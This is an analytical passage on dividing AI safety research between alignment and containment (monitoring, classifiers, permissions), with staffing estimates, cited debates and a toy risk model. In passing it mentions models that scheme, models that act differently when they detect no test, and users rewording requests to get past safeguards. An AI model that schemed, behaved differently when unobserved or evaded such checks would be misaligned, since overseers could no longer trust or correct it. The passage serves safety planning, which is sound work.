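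### Estimates of staffing and proposed ratios

A 2026 estimate put 5% to 6% of technical safety researchers on containment and 20% to 25% on alignment. It came from a proponent of the argument that alignment works over a wider range of models than containment. Most of the other researchers work on neither, but in areas such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

| People counted | Containment | Alignment | Alignment to containment |
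|---|---|---|---|
| About 750 at established organisations | 40 | 180 | 4.5 to 1 |
| About 1,500, including independent researchers, fellows and student groups | 100 | 300 | 3 to 1 |

These figures are rough. The proponent started from an analysis of the field in 2025 and adjusted the numbers by judgement. Even the current ratio depends on whether one counts people outside established organisations.

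The proposal was to raise the number of people working on alignment to about eight for each person working on containment. If the 40 people at established organisations kept working on containment, alignment would need 320 people, 140 more than now. The proponent wanted the additional people to come from other areas, such as interpretability, and not from containment.

The ratio depends mainly on three judgements. The first is that containment work has about a quarter of the impact of the same amount of alignment work. The second is that researchers will run out of good ideas in containment about twice as fast. The third, which favours containment, is that an additional person should achieve about twice as much there because so few people work on it. The proponent gave reasons for the direction of each judgement but guessed the sizes, and thought that missing the ideal ratio by a factor of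 two would not be a serious mistake.

That makes the main disagreement smaller than it looks. A reader who thought containment deserved more suggested putting three or four times as many people on alignment as on containment, partly because developers are already willing to improve alignment for commercial reasons. That is roughly the current ratio, and about a factor of two below 8 to 1.

An earlier proposal was much further from the current split. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu guessed that the post's readers should be divided about evenly between the two fields. Xu reasoned that people should keep moving between them until one more person would reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount in either. By this reasoning, a reader working on alignment had about a 45% chance of doing more good by switching. Xu called the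 even split naive, and it applied only to the post's readers, so it isn't a direct estimate for a laboratory's whole staff. A researcher who works on containment later guessed that about 20% of all safety work, and perhaps 30% at laboratories, should go to forms of containment that don't rely on looking inside the model. That is several times the current share.

Wentworth objected to Xu's way of deciding, arguing that in a complex project, work that does not address a bottleneck achieves almost nothing. It is therefore better, Wentworth argued, for many people to attempt the central problem, each with a small chance of success, than to make steady progress on something else. Xu agreed that bottlenecks deserve priority but doubted that anyone could tell in advance where they would be. Because containment had received so little work, Xu thought that doing more would help people find out. Xu's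 argument supports some further work on containment, but it weakens as the field grows and people learn where the bottlenecks are.

Others in the discussion questioned whether research divides neatly enough for any ratio to make sense. Disconnecting a model from the internet is clearly containment, and the theory of debate between AIs is clearly alignment. But detecting unusual behaviour, testing what a model can do, and using one model to criticise another's work could help with either. It may be easier to classify reasons for confidence than people. A laboratory can be confident because it believes its model would not do something harmful, or because it believes the model could not do it without getting caught, and it can ask how good its evidence is for each belief.

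### A small model of the split

A simple model shows how the best split depends on assumptions. Suppose a laboratory has eight units of effort. It puts x into dispositions and y into containment, so x + y = 8, and

risk = (1 + x)⁻² × [(1 + y)⁻² + c]

The first factor represents the chance that the model attempts harm, and the second the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Both fall with effort, quickly at first and then more slowly. The constant c is the part of the safeguards' failure that no amount of containment work removes, perhaps because the safeguards share failures with the model or erode in use. The numbers are illustrative, and the result is a relative level of risk, not a probability.

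At the best split, moving a little effort either way would make no difference to the risk. This gives the condition

1 + x = (1 + y) + c(1 + y)³

With no floor (c = 0), the best split is 4 to 4. With c = 0.04, it moves to about 5.1 for dispositions and 2.9 for containment, because some of the containment effort would have gone into failures that containment cannot prevent.

The floor could equally be under dispositions, because tests cannot rule out rare failures. If it is there instead, the best split reverses to 2.9 for dispositions and 5.1 for containment. If both have the same floor, the best split returns to 4 to 4, but the risk is four times what it would be with no floors.

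Nobody knows which floor is higher, so it helps to see how much risk each split would carry if the assumption behind it were wrong. The table gives the relative risk multiplied by 1,000, and each split lists the effort on dispositions first.

| What is true | 4 to 4 | 5.1 to 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Floor under containment | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Floor under dispositions | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.8 |

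An even split is never the worst of the three choices, and it is at most 13% worse than the best. Compared with an even split, choosing correctly between the other two lowers the risk a little when there is a floor, while choosing wrongly raises it by about 40%. A laboratory that is confident about where the floor lies should lean that way, but an unsure one would do better to stay near an even split.

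Lowering a floor can also reduce risk more than choosing the best split. With c = 0.04 under containment, moving from an even split to the best one cuts the risk by 11%. Halving c and then choosing the best split again cuts it by a further 20%. Making safeguards fail for different reasons, or keeping them from eroding, could therefore reduce risk more than moving people between teams.

The model produces a ratio near 8 to 1 only with stronger assumptions. Either the floor under containment is about 0.92, which means that even perfect containment could only cut the risk roughly in half, or alignment work is more effective than containment. If a unit of alignment work reduces risk four times as fast as a unit of containment, as the proponent of 8 to 1 guessed, the best split with no floor is 7 to 1. If it is only twice as fast, the best split is about 2.4 to 1. The case for 8 to 1 therefore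 depends heavily on the factor of four, which nobody has measured.

The model treats the two factors as separate, although an AI system that makes only honest mistakes is also easier to contain. It also omits research that serves both aims, and it treats a unit of effort as the same in both fields, although a unit might be a researcher's year in one and the cost of running a monitor in the other.

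### Different splits for different problems

A laboratory can divide its effort differently for different tasks. It needs to put little of that effort into the system's dispositions where withholding a permission is easy and effective, and much more where the task requires that permission.

Anthropic's policy already varies in this way. Its plans against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons consist mainly of classifiers, controls on who may use a model without them, and tests of how easily attackers can get past them. Its recommendations about sabotage by models also rely on the models' dispositions. This makes sense, because a person trying to build a weapon will keep rewording requests to get around a model's training, while a well-aligned model has no reason to try to get around its limits.

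Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer use most forms of containment, because users can run the model on their own machines without the company's classifiers or permissions. Alignment also offers limited protection. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can quickly undo it. For the most dangerous knowledge, the remaining options are to filter it out of the training data or not release the weights.

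The right split probably also changes as models improve. Developers can test containment safeguards on the actual model and in its actual setting shortly before they use it, whereas alignment research may need years to produce a method that works. Researchers who developed much of the case for containment once wrote that, to prepare for powerful AI arriving within eight years, a laboratory should put its better team on containment and the other on reducing the chance of scheming. One of them later explained that this advice was for a laboratory about to train and deploy a dangerous system, not for the research done beforehand. An organisation could therefore employ more alignment researchers now and still give containment priority when it deploys a dangerous model.

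In the small model, the best split also changes as total effort grows. If containment failures have a floor of 0.04, the best ratio of work on dispositions to work on containment is about 1.8 to 1 with eight units of effort, but nearly 7 to 1 with 80. Early containment work removes the failures that are easy to prevent, and later work increasingly runs into the floor. If the floor is on disposition failures instead, the same growth favours containment. A field that is expanding quickly should therefore keep checking which kind of work has stopped producing results.

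The division of effort also depends on who pays. A business that buys access to a model should put nearly all its effort into permissions, monitoring and the choice of model. A laboratory can work on both training and containment but may not want to pay for both. OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for its new monitoring, which removes one reason for customers to avoid the monitoring but gives OpenAI a reason to make it cheaper.

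*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where the computing power for extra safety research should come from. In Gan's model, a laboratory can take it from customers or from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety research more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. The better source depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology. If they would gain a great deal, delay would be a large loss, so the computing power should come from customers. Below a certain gain, it should come from capability research as well.

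In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Safety research funded by customers and done mostly early lowers this to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a case with a lower starting chance. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are weak evidence of the real chance of catastrophe. A more useful result is that committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. This partly supports fixed minimum shares, such as those proposed by the AI Futures Project, a research group. But Gan treats safety research as a single activity, so a laboratory that adopted such a minimum would still have to decide how to divide it.

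What people outside the laboratories should fund or research depends on what companies already do. Suppose the right overall ratio of alignment to containment research is 8 to 1, the laboratories work at 16 to 1, and outsiders do as much research as the laboratories. Outsiders should then work at about 5 to 1. If companies improve alignment anyway because customers prefer well-behaved models, outsiders can do more good by working on containment and on the parts of alignment that don't increase sales, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when it detects no signs of a test.
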